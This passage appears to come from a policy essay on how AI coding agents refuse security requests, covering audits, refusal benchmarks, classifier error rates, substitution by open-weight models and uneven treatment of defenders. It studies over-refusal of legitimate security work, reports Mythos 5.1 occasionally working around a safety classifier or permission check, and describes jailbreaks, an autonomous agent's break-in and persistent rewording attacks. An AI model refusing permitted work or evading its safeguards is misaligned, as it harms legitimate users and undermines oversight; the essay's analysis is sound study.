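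The people who appeal are also unrepresentative. They have time, write well, and are fairly sure they did nothing wrong. Someone who half-suspects that their request was forbidden will drop it. A provider that learned only from appeals would hear about wrongful refusals but miss the harmful requests it allowed, because an attacker who gets a working exploit has no reason to complain.

Douek's argument is weaker for closed accounts. A ban can stop a small company's work for weeks, so a careful second look is worthwhile even if it changes nothing for anyone else. Appeals can also expose a faulty rule. GitHub responded to EFF's letter about one project, youtube-dl, by changing how it reviewed every similar claim. Social networks show that appeals can work on a large scale. Goodman notes that Meta reversed about 198,000 hate speech decisions on appeal in the last quarter of 2022. But a company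 can keep reversing that many decisions every quarter without making fewer mistakes.

Independent audits would do more for individual refusals. An auditor could take a random sample of blocked requests, have experts judge them by hand, and publish the share that were harmless, with separate figures for tasks such as debugging and penetration testing. A sample of 1,000 would estimate that share to within about three percentage points. Repeating the audit after each change to the classifier would show users whether the share had risen, which they now have to infer from their own refused requests.

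Published error rates would need careful definitions. At the less cautious setting in the same example, the classifier stopped 90 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. The provider could truthfully report that it wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests, even though 99% of its blocks are mistakes, so an honest report would give both figures.

Missed attacks are harder to count. Of the roughly 990,000 requests that classifier allowed, 10 were harmful, so an auditor who read 10,000 of the allowed requests would most likely find none. Auditors would have to send test attacks instead and report how many got through. They would also need access to customers' private code, which some customers pay providers not to keep.

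Outsiders can do some of this without permission. Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025), in *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, develop ways to audit how chatbots moderate election-related questions across languages and interfaces. Researchers could test coding agents the same way, by sending matched requests that should get the same answer. But a tester who sends hundreds of borderline security requests might well lose their account, and researchers can't use test requests to measure what share of real users a provider blocks.

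On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the DSA, making it the first AI chatbot to receive such a designation (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). From January 2027 OpenAI must assess the risks its service creates, undergo independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. These duties are much closer to what Douek wants than a right to appeal is.

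They may not extend to Codex. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that the designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, and that it is unclear how much of the rest of the chatbot it covers. They see an argument for including the chat function as a "related system". OpenAI has said that its account-level checks can carry over between ChatGPT and Codex, so risky-looking work in Codex may slow a person's requests in ChatGPT. Someone could try to stretch the "related system" argument to Codex on that basis, since an auditor examining those checks would have a reason to ask what triggered them. The designation doesn't affect Claude Code.

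## Whether refusals keep harmful software from being written

An audit could show how often a provider blocks harmless requests, but not what people did afterward. Someone refused a program by one coding agent may get it from another. If the other agent is just as good, the refusal prevents almost no harm and gives the provider almost no power over the user. A refusal may prevent a serious attack when no other agent can do the job, but the provider then also decides whether a legitimate user can build their program at all.

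### How alternatives change both sides

Suppose 100 attackers each send a provider one malicious request, and the provider blocks 90 of them. If a fifth of the blocked attackers have no equal alternative, the refusals stop 18 of them. The provider can truthfully report that it blocks 90% of malicious requests, although 82 of the 100 attackers still get what they wanted. If the provider also blocks legitimate requests from 100 users, and a fifth of them have no equal alternative, 20 of them go without.

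If four-fifths of each group had no alternative, the refusals would stop 72 attackers and 80 legitimate users. Both numbers quadruple, so the ratio between them stays the same, but the provider's judgement affects four times as many people. The argument from concentrated power is therefore weak when anyone can get the help elsewhere and strong when only one company sells it.

Attackers and legitimate users may have different alternatives, though. Attackers don't care about software licences or company policy, while a bank's programmer may have an employer who approves only one agent. If a tenth of the 90 blocked attackers and half of the 100 blocked legitimate users had no equal alternative, the refusals would stop 9 attackers and 50 legitimate users. Verified access has the opposite effect, because it gives legitimate users an alternative that most attackers can't get. If it left only 5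 of the 100 legitimate users without an alternative, the provider could still stop 18 attackers while stopping far fewer legitimate users.

A provider therefore can't defend a refusal by saying both that it prevents serious harm and that the user can easily go elsewhere, at least if both claims are about the same kind of user. Critics have the same problem if they call a refusal both futile and a dangerous use of power. But some users can replace a coding agent more easily than others. A state hacking group can run its own model on its own servers, which would be hard for the small shop owner.

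### What tests of refusal measure

Researchers have mostly studied the first number in the example, the share of malicious requests that a model refuses. Young and Moody (2026), in *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, reviewed thirteen public collections of prompts that test this, released between 2023 and 2025. The collections range from 100 to 12,662 prompts. Researchers send the prompts to a set of models and count how many the models turn down, or how many end in working malicious code. These are some of the results:

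| Collection | What the researchers tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (2023) | 520 short requests about malware, fraud, weapons and disinformation | Nearly all refused when asked plainly |
| RMCBench (2024) | 473 requests to write malicious code or work on existing code | 40% refused for new code, 12% for existing code |
| MalwareBench (2025) | 320 malware requests, with and without jailbreaks | 61% refused without jailbreaks, 40% with them |
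| CIRCLE (2025) | 1,260 requests to run programs that use up a computer's memory, disk or processor | 7.1% refused by OpenAI's o4-mini, 0.5% by GPT-4.1 |
| JAWS-Bench (2025) | Malicious requests to models working as coding agents | Agents accepted 61% of text-only requests on average |

These five results measure different things. A model that refuses to write a virus may still write a program that fills up a disk, so CIRCLE's low refusal rates don't contradict AdvBench's high ones. Another collection, Scam2Prompt, consists of innocent-looking programming requests, and a model fails if its code links to a scam site. The right response is code without such links, but a model that refused every request would also get a perfect score, even though it would be useless.

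A model will also look safer if more of the prompts in a collection are requests for explanations rather than programs. In an unpublished test of thirteen coding models, Young and Moody found that the models almost always refused to explain harmful topics but were more willing to write programs on the same topics. The gap in refusal rates ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points across the models.

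A person or a program also has to decide whether each answer counts as a refusal. None of the thirteen collections includes the standard statistic for agreement between independent judges. MalwareBench did check its automated judge against human experts, and they agreed about 80% of the time. With that much disagreement, I would not read much into a difference of a few points between two models.

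These scores are also out of date. Most of the models tested, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, are several generations old, and providers now run separate classifiers alongside their strongest models.

Refusal rates vary just as widely in newer tests. In July, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most of 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose, but none of 10 tasks that asked it to develop working exploits and stated no such purpose. By contrast, the testing company Vals AI recorded refusals on nearly 100% of its cybersecurity questions to Fable 5, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*.

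Anthropic's own tests suggest that its models are getting stricter. On security tasks in Claude Code, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models, and Anthropic reports that the model still helped with dual-use and benign security work.

None of these tests can measure substitution, because a test prompt has no real user behind it who might try another model.

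### The models that reproduced Fable 5's output

Anthropic came closer to measuring substitution in June 2026, when it checked whether other models could reproduce what Amazon's researchers had got from Fable 5, which included the list of vulnerabilities and code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried could produce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much weaker model.

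Almost every attacker had an equally good alternative source for this output, so blocking it prevented almost no harm. Anthropic blocked it anyway, which led to more false positives. Blocked requests fall back to Opus 4.8, one of the models that reproduced the disputed work. Unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards also block the request, some users will get the same help from Anthropic a moment later. This fallback makes the block a fairly small inconvenience for legitimate users, but it also means the block does little to stop anyone else.

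Anthropic ran the comparison while trying to end the suspension of Fable 5, so it had a strong interest in finding that the output was ordinary. In its announcement, it didn't state how many attempts each model needed or whether the rival models had their usual safeguards switched on. The comparison also covers only the vulnerabilities in one report. Anthropic maintains that the model underlying Fable 5 can find and exploit flaws better than any other, so the results might well have differed on a harder task.

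### Which other agents developers can use

Developers have several coding agents to choose from, and many already use more than one. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports on a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July. About 39% used Claude Code at work, 21% GitHub Copilot, 16% Codex and 12% Cursor. Another 9% used JetBrains' own AI tools, 7% the open-source agent OpenCode and 6% Google's Antigravity. These shares add up to more than 100%, so some developers could take a refused request to another agent they already use.

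They also change agents quickly. In January, Codex had only 3% and Claude Code 18%. Cursor fell from 18% to 12% over the same period. JetBrains sells competing tools and also integrates several of these agents, but it's hard to see how that would explain such large changes.

However, a market with seven agents may have fewer than seven sets of rules. A developer who leaves Claude Code for Cursor and selects Claude there may run into the same refusal. OpenCode's users can read and change its code, but if they connect it to a closed model, the model's provider still decides what the model refuses. Amplifying counts only five coding agents that customers can host themselves. For someone trying to get around a refusal, the choice of model usually matters more than the choice of agent.

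### How far behind open-weight models are

An open-weight model is the most dependable alternative because its developer can't take it back. Researchers usually measure how far it lags behind closed models by finding an older closed model with similar scores and counting the months between the two releases.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that leading open-weight models trail the frontier by 4 to 7 months in cybersecurity. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. On longer attacks against simulated networks, it matched only Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months.

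Other estimates are similar. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of 6 to 7 months in cybersecurity as of October 2026. In May, Epoch AI put the average lag in overall capability at four months. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can't train models on private questions they haven't seen, so the private tests are probably the better guide to unfamiliar work.

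A lag of half a year can mean a large difference in what the models can do. In July the British and American institutes tested Moonshot's newer model, Kimi K3, on 41 flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The most serious outcome is an exploit that lets an attacker run any code on the victim's machine. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 achieved this on none of the 41 flaws, while the strongest US models averaged 20. Kimi K3 was therefore not an equal substitute for an attacker who needed such an exploit.

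The gap was similar for long operations. The institutes also used a simulated company network on which a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the strongest US models reached step 28.5. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that GLM-5.2 often managed the early stages of long attacks but completed none of them.

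Kimi K3 completed the simulated attack in one of its ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended business systems by itself if someone gave it a way in. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, which makes it a poor model of a bank's network but perhaps a reasonable one of a small shop's. If a provider refuses to help attack a small shop, a criminal willing to make repeated attempts could already get that help from an open-weight model.

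According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai's GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known vulnerabilities. Among the models Z.ai tested, only those two were better at developing exploits. Z.ai initially limited GLM-5.3 to selected security partners, but by October Epoch AI ranked it as the top open-weight model for cybersecurity. Epoch's researchers then used it to turn security fixes for six Firefox releases into working exploits before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per release.

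Meanwhile OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which scored 100% on the same benchmark of Chrome flaws, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. So the strongest closed models still have capabilities that open-weight models lack, but those capabilities change every few months. Refusals by these closed models can therefore give defenders the head start that OpenAI's case for refusing depends on, but only until open-weight models catch up.

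Price is a small obstacle to using an open-weight model. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with either of the two Claude models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. Hardware is a bigger obstacle for anyone who wants to run a model privately. Willison (2026) gives GLM-5.2's size as 1.51 terabytes in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*, which is far too large for an ordinary laptop. A company can rent suitable servers. The shop owner could use a copy hosted by another company, though that company could set its own rules.

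### Whether rivals refuse the same requests

Developers who are refused by one coding agent can turn to another capable one only if it doesn't refuse the same requests. When Fable 5 came out in June, Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* described its filters as "almost certainly stricter" than those of any other frontier model. If Fable 5 blocked a developer's security request at that point, the developer had a fair chance of getting help from OpenAI.

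OpenAI has since moved closer to Anthropic's position. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI announced in September that it would limit Astra's most advanced security features to a small group of testers, and warned that the safeguards might flag legitimate work. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse harmful security requests more reliably. Android Central reported that, at launch, Astra would review code for security problems but would not create exploits. Someone who wants to develop exploits and is rejected from both companies' verified-access programmes therefore has to use a weaker model.

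The Chinese open-weight models have different limits. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits or attacks in the joint British and American tests, and GLM-5.2 mostly refused only when a request stated a malicious purpose. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without extra filters, so Z.ai's hosted service might refuse more. But CAISI also notes that people who host an open-weight model themselves can remove its refusals, so even GLM-5.2's refusal of openly malicious requests won't stop a determined attacker.

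How much a refusal achieves therefore depends on the task. Any leading agent will help secure the shop's login page. Refusing to write the password script prevents very little, because many models could write it. Refusing to build a new exploit for an up-to-date browser prevents more, because the best open-weight models remain less reliable at such work. Anthropic's wide safety margin mostly covers easier tasks, where attackers have the most alternatives, so it probably prevents less harm than the number of blocked requests suggests. A better justification for the margin is that it keeps jailbreaks from reaching the harder tasks.

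### What people do after a refusal

The best-documented case of someone switching models after a refusal involves defenders investigating an attack. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The company's staff first tried to use leading commercial models to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the providers' safeguards blocked these requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The staff then switched to GLM-5.2, running on the company's own servers, and finished in hours a job that would usually take days.

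Hugging Face complained that usage policies restricted its investigators but not its attacker. OpenAI then disclosed that the attack had come from one of its internal tests, which it was running without the classifiers it uses on public models. After testing the incident again, OpenAI said it believed those classifiers would have prevented it, though it had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion. Even so, the break-in is poor evidence that attackers avoid refusals by switching to open-weight models, because the test had no classifiers to avoid.

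The Hugging Face case is better evidence about legitimate users. Hugging Face could replace the blocked help because it had servers and expertise and knew open-weight models well. A hospital responding to a cyberattack might have none of these, and would then be among the one-fifth of users in the example who get no help.

Other reports describe people who switched models. SiliconANGLE (2026) covered a developer's claim that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused to. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* mentions AI researchers who kept using GLM-5.2 partly because it had no "rollbacks" (apparently meaning fallback) when they worked on frontier systems. Axios reported that the security company Dream had found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, but the report does not show that the attackers had first tried a closed model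 and been refused.

Nobody has published a count of projects abandoned after a refusal. The known cases come from people who finished the work some other way, since someone who gives up on a small script has little reason to write about it. Unlike outsiders, providers can see whether a user rewords a blocked request, accepts the fallback answer or ends the session, but a user who ends the session may have given up or switched to a competitor's product.

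A provider could run an experiment in which it allows a random half of the low-risk requests it normally blocks as a precaution, then asks both groups of users a month later whether they finished the work. The difference in completion rates would give a reasonable estimate of how many legitimate projects these refusals stop. No provider could responsibly do this with requests for ransomware, and attackers wouldn't answer the survey honestly, so the share of attackers whom refusals stop will be much harder to measure.

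## How accurate and how even refusals are

Harmful requests are probably so rare that most of the requests even a very accurate classifier flags will be harmless. Suppose that 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, and that a classifier catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of a million requests, 100 are harmful, and the classifier catches 99 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless requests, so about 1 flagged request in 100 is harmful.

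Engineers call this share the classifier's precision. Catching every malicious request would hardly change it. Half of the flagged requests would be malicious if the provider wrongly flagged only about 0.01% of harmless requests instead of 1%. The provider could also raise precision by using the classifier only on riskier traffic. If 1 request in 100 were malicious, as might be true of requests for working exploits, half of the requests flagged by the same classifier would be malicious.

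Coding agents make wrongful flags more noticeable, because one task can involve dozens of checks. If each check has a 0.1% chance of stopping harmless work and the mistakes are independent, a task with 50 checks has about a 5% chance of an interruption. The mistakes probably aren't independent, though. When an agent reads a log full of attack commands, the log stays in its context, so the same text may trigger one check after another.

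### Refusals at a student cyber-defence competition

The most detailed evidence about legitimate security users comes from a student contest. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, a US event in which teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The requests went to three models from 2024: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3. Each exchange was a single question and answer, so the study tested the models as chatbots, not coding agents.

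The models refused 291 of the requests, or 12.2%. Claude refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. The highest refusal rate was 43.8%, for system hardening, which means closing off weaknesses in how a computer is set up. The models refused 34.3% of requests about analysing malware, 22.7% about assessing vulnerabilities and 18.9% about responding to an attack, but none about analysing logs. The small shop owner's request for a more secure login page is a kind of hardening, so a 2024 model might have refused it.

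All three models are long out of date, so these rates don't show how often developers meet refusals now. The study is more useful for what it suggests about why models refuse defenders.

The models refused requests more often when students used attackers' vocabulary. Campbell and colleagues searched the requests for eleven words, including "exploit", "payload" and "shell". The models refused 30.5% of the requests that contained one of these words and 11.2% of the others. The others were whatever else the students had asked, although the paper describes them as equivalent in meaning. Some of the gap may therefore come from what the students wanted rather than how they worded it.

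Stating a legitimate purpose didn't help either. The models refused 21.8% of requests with a phrase such as "authorized" or "blue team" (the defending side), compared with 11.6% of the rest. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models learned to associate such claims with jailbreaks, since attackers often pretend to be security researchers. When they had a model rewrite the requests without the claims, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. In one example, a student asked for a program that would try default passwords on every web application on a network, to train people for a competition try-out. Llama refused, but it gave a full answer when the request mentioned only a "cybersecurity challenge" and a wish to improve skills.

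This experiment may exaggerate the effect. The appendix describes rewriting requests that the models had refused, but models' answers vary between attempts, so resubmitting the same requests unchanged might also have lowered the refusal rate. Llama's refusal also wasn't obviously a mistake. The student wanted an attack tool, much like the shop owner's password script, and Anthropic's current rules would block it for an unverified user.

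Campbell and colleagues found the highest refusal rate, 50%, among requests that contained both an attack word and a claim of authorisation. But there were only about ten such requests, judging by the published percentages.

The counts of refusals are approximate too. A program searched each answer for set phrases, so an answer that helped but warned that a technique "could be misused for" harm would have counted as a refusal. When three of the researchers read 200 answers, they judged 35% to be refusals, while the program had flagged 50%. The researchers therefore treat their rates as upper bounds, which is plausible but not certain. Their figures imply that the program wrongly flagged 35 of the 200 answers and missed 5 refusals. In the full collection, it left about 2,100 answers unflagged, and if even a small share of those were refusals, they could cancel out the answers it wrongly flagged.

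Keyword matching explains few of the refusals. Campbell and colleagues trained programs to predict which requests the models had refused, and scored them on a scale where guessing gets 0.5 and perfect prediction gets 1. A program given only whether a request contained an attack word or a claim of authorisation scored 0.572. One that used a numerical summary of the request's meaning scored 0.827. Attack words appeared in only about 1 request in 20, so they could not have predicted most refusals. The researchers conclude that models react to how closely a request resembles harmful material. Defenders' requests will often resemble such material because they describe attacks in order to stop them.

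Nobody knows whether the refusals hurt the students. The paper mentions comparing each team's refusal rate with its competition score but gives no result.

### Tests of security agents in 2026

Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, tested newer models as agents with tools and a spending limit. They tested attack skills with Cybench, a set of 39 hacking puzzles in which an agent must find a hidden piece of text in a sealed practice environment. They tested defence skills with 31 questions about a defaced website and a ransomware infection at a fictional company, which the agents answered mainly by searching logs. Each model tried every task three times, for 117 attack runs and 93 defence runs per model.

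| Model | Attack runs refused (of 117) | Puzzles solved | Defence runs with a refusal (of 93) | Defence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 117 | 0% | 5 | 88.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 106 | 9.4% | 0 | 91.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 39 | 65.8% | 0 | 92.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 10 | 79.5% | 0 | 83.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 94.1% | 0 | 81.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 76.2% | 2 | 93.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0 | 86.4% | 0 | 73.0% |

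Fable 5 refused every puzzle before using any tools, so its score of zero reflects its safeguards, not its ability. Anthropic meant to block such work, since it puts hacking in its high-risk dual-use category, even though the puzzles put no real victim at risk and security students solve similar ones to learn. The researchers connected to Fable 5 through Anthropic's service for developers, which passes blocked requests to another model only if the developer turns on fallback. Claude's own apps would have passed a blocked user to Opus 4.8, which solved about three-quarters of the puzzles.

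The defence results probably aren't as great an improvement on 2024 as they seem. The 2024 models refused more than a third of the students' requests about malware but none of their requests about logs, and the 2026 tasks consisted mostly of log searches. Kassianik and colleagues also didn't test system hardening, which the older models refused most often.

Kassianik and colleagues repeated the GPT-5.6 runs after OpenAI verified their account in July. Sol's score on the puzzles rose from 9.4% to 87.2%. They warn that this wasn't a controlled comparison, because the dates differed and OpenAI may have changed other things in between. Sol's defence score fell from 91.4% to 78.8% over the same period, which verification can't easily explain. Even so, Sol had refused 106 of the 117 original attack runs, so verification is the most likely reason for most of the rise.

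### How a helpful model can come with a strict filter

In Anthropic's test, the model underneath Fable 5 almost never refused legitimate requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes a test in Claude Code with 61 malicious requests, such as writing malware, and 61 legitimate ones, such as scanning a network or testing a website for vulnerabilities. Anthropic ran each request ten times on Mythos 5, the underlying model, without classifiers. It refused 90.25% of the malicious requests and helped with 99.64% of the legitimate ones, failing to help in about 2 of 610 legitimate attempts.

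Opus 4.8 was more cautious than Mythos 5. It refused 95.24% of the malicious requests but helped with only 94.84% of the legitimate ones. If 100 of every million requests like these were malicious, Opus 4.8 would refuse about five more of those 100 than Mythos 5, and would fail to help with about 48,000 more of the legitimate ones.

Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5, but it refused all of Kassianik and colleagues' puzzles because of its classifiers. Anthropic left Fable 5 out of the Claude Code test because it wanted to measure the model's own behaviour, and the classifiers might have stopped a request before it reached the model. The test also counts as legitimate some work that the classifiers are supposed to stop. For example, Anthropic wanted Mythos 5 to help test a website for vulnerabilities, but penetration testing is in the category that Fable 5 blocks. A provider can therefore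 report truthfully that its model almost never refuses legitimate security work, even if its classifiers stop much of that work.

The filter has two stages, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. A probe, which reads the model's internal calculations, screens all traffic and passes on anything that seems related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then examines that traffic, and the filter combines its result with the probe's to decide whether to block the conversation. The probe can be imprecise because the requests it selects get a closer look before any are blocked. Malicious requests should also be more common among cybersecurity requests than among requests in general, so a larger share of the second stage's blocks should be correct than if it screened all traffic.

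In another Anthropic test, with the classifiers switched on, Fable 5 declined 0.01% of harmless questions on sensitive subjects through the developer service and 0.49% in the Claude app. The questions covered 16 areas of Anthropic's policy, but they were single questions, not long coding tasks, and Anthropic counted only those that went unanswered. A question that fell back to Opus 4.8 would presumably still have been answered, so a model can have a tiny refusal rate and still switch users to a weaker model fairly often.

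The classifiers catch misuse that the model allows. Without them, Mythos 5 complied with nearly 10% of the malicious requests in Claude Code. Anthropic also built an automated attacker that could send up to 400 messages, split a task into smaller pieces, and return to an earlier point in the conversation after a block. It completed 73% of its tasks against Opus 4.7, 57% against Opus 4.8, and 5% against Fable 5.

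Skilled testers at the UK's AI Security Institute got further. Within a few hours, they had a jailbreak that made Fable 5 answer individual questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it through several steps of an attack, but not reliably through a whole one.

### What users complained about and what changed

Complaints about mistaken blocks started before Fable 5. In February 2026, a developer using GPT-5.3-Codex in the Cursor editor reported that OpenAI's checks kept flagging requests to restart Python programs and inspect a database on the developer's own computer. In April, Claude Code blocked the security blogger's question about git hooks.

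Fable 5 brought many more complaints in June. According to SC Media, Valentina Palmiotti, who heads offensive security research at IBM's X-Force, wrote that it rejected anything "tangentially cyber related", including requests to read a blog post. Matt Suiche, another experienced security researcher, said that even asking it to "write secure code" triggered the safeguards.

Complaints from security professionals can't show how often other developers were blocked. But some of the blocks they reported were mistakes by Anthropic's own standard. Anthropic lists secure coding, debugging, log analysis and incident response as benign work that the classifiers aren't meant to stop.

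Independent testers ran into the filters as well. A chart in *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* puts Fable 5's fallback rate at 100% on ProgramBench, a programming benchmark, so its results there at least partly measure Opus 4.8. For *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an outsider sent Fable 5 harmless multiple-choice exam questions through Claude Code and used Opus 4.8 as a comparison. The write-up warns that Anthropic can adjust the classifier without changing the model, so any measured rate may soon be out of date.

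The classifier Anthropic added in July made things worse for programmers. The August update helped only with biology, so programmers got no improvement until Fable 5.1 in September.

ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* reports Anthropic's figure as a 60% reduction in false positives. Kelly, writing for the software vendor Waxell, quotes Anthropic as promising Claude Code users "around 60% fewer interventions per session". These are different measures, because an intervention is any interruption by the safeguards, justified or not. Interventions could fall because the classifier produces fewer false positives, because Anthropic has decided to allow more, or because the classifier misses more attacks.

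Anthropic decided to allow more with Fable 5.1. Anyone can use it to look for vulnerabilities in source code, but it still blocks searches for them in compiled programs, which computers can run but people can't easily read. Anthropic reasons that defenders usually have the source code and attackers often don't.

The company also tested Fable 5.1 on a sample of real cybersecurity traffic from Opus 4.7 and 4.8. It had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions, then checked how many of them each model's safeguards would block. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. This is better evidence about coding agents than invented prompts, because the requests came from real users. But it depends on the language model's judgement of what counts as defensive, and that model may make some of the same mistakes as the classifier.

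If malicious requests are as rare as in the made-up example, most blocks would still be mistaken after a 60% fall in false positives. The classifier would wrongly flag about 4,000 requests in a million instead of about 10,000, and about 1 flagged request in 40 would be malicious.

Anthropic's definition of a false positive also excludes some blocks of legitimate requests. It covers only blocked uses that the classifier isn't intended to block. If Fable 5.1 turns away a hired penetration tester, the request is legitimate, but the classifier is designed to block it, so Anthropic could eliminate false positives and still block the tester.

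The newest models work in much the same way. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* warns that the safeguards reroute "many queries" about cybersecurity and biology to less capable models. The page gives benchmark scores for coding, cybersecurity and robotics but no false-positive rate. Cybersecurity requests that the classifiers flag still go to Opus 4.8, which now trails the user's chosen model by much more than it did in June.

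OpenAI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refused fewer harmless ones. That result covers requests in general. Security workers may not benefit much, because the standard version of Astra won't write exploits.

### Who bears the mistakes

A low average block rate can conceal large differences between users. Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions. If security work made up 3% of sessions and the safeguards interrupted every one of them, the average could still be below 5%, and most users would never notice a problem. The real distribution isn't public, but Fable 5 refused all 117 puzzle runs, which suggests that people who do lawful offensive security work are blocked far more often than other users.

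Independent researchers probably fare worse than firms. Sol's results suggest that verification can turn a nearly useless tool into a very good one, but the programmes for attack testing accept only organisations. An independent researcher can explain the purpose of a request, but the explanation helps little if nobody can check it. In 2024, students who mentioned their authorisation met more refusals. Anthropic's recent tests found that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5, which the company treats as a weakness. That concern is justified, because an attacker can make the same claim, but an honest person without an employer has no better evidence to offer.

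Anthropic is also starting to use "account trust signals" to help determine which requests its classifiers block. This could spare established users many mistaken blocks. But if the signals include an account's age or spending, newcomers and hobbyists would be blocked more often than companies for identical requests.

Campbell and colleagues argue that mistaken refusals burden defenders more than attackers, who can choose models without safeguards. Kassianik and colleagues' results support this for fairly simple attacks. DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model, refused none of the puzzles and solved 86.4% of them, at $1.45 per solution. The argument is weaker for the hardest attacks, where open-weight models still lag, and for log analysis, where the strictest public model refused very little.

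Campbell and colleagues expected the imbalance to grow as agents take over because an agent can't rephrase a refused request, but newer agents can. In fewer than 0.01% of the internal exchanges it monitored, Anthropic caught Mythos 5.1 doing things like working around a safety classifier or a broken permission check to finish a user's task. Anthropic regards this as misbehaviour, so a well-behaved agent should stop when a classifier blocks it. But an attacker can tell an agent to keep rewording the request, as Anthropic's automated attacker did for up to 400 messages. If a classifier caught 99% of malicious requests and each attempt were independent, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Real attempts aren't independent, and the provider may close the account first, but persistence helps attackers more than it helps a defender in the middle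 of an emergency.

The rule about compiled programs also treats defenders unequally. A company that writes its own software can have Fable 5.1 search the source code for vulnerabilities. The shop owner may rely on a payment plug-in that comes only in compiled form, and would need further approval to have the model check it. The rule is reasonable because attackers benefit from this kind of search, but it disadvantages people who depend on software they didn't write.

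Much less is known about how refusals vary by language. Anthropic tested harmless questions in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian, but its overall refusal rate combines all seven. If each language had the same number of questions, the 0.49% rate in the Claude app could mean 3.4% in one language and none in the other six. The 0.01% rate through the developer service is too low to allow much of a gap. Neither rate includes fallbacks, so neither would show whether Hindi speakers are switched to a weaker model more often than English speakers.

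Neither Campbell and colleagues nor Kassianik and colleagues compared languages. To do so fairly, researchers would need to send the same coding requests in each language, have native speakers check that the translations sound natural, and count fallbacks as well as refusals. They could also use matched requests to look for unequal treatment by political identity. Because error rates are low, telling a 1% block rate from a 2% one with reasonable confidence would take roughly 2,300 harmless requests in each language.

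## Refusals of rival and politically disfavoured software

Users have little reason to doubt a provider's motives when it refuses to write ransomware, but they have more when the blocked software would compete with the provider's own product or serve people its home government dislikes. In those cases, a rule made for safety can block the same request as a rule made for profit or politics. The clearest examples are Fable 5's limits on AI research and a Chinese model's treatment of customers linked to Tibet and Falun Gong.

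### Fable 5's hidden limits on AI research

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it published a 319-page system card describing how it had tested and restricted the model. One passage covered requests to help develop frontier language models, including work on software for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), systems that spread training across many computers, and the design of AI chips. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but less effectively. Users would see a fallback when a security request was blocked, but the limits on AI development would "not be visible to the user", as quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026).

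Anthropic named three ways of weakening the answers:

- Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives.
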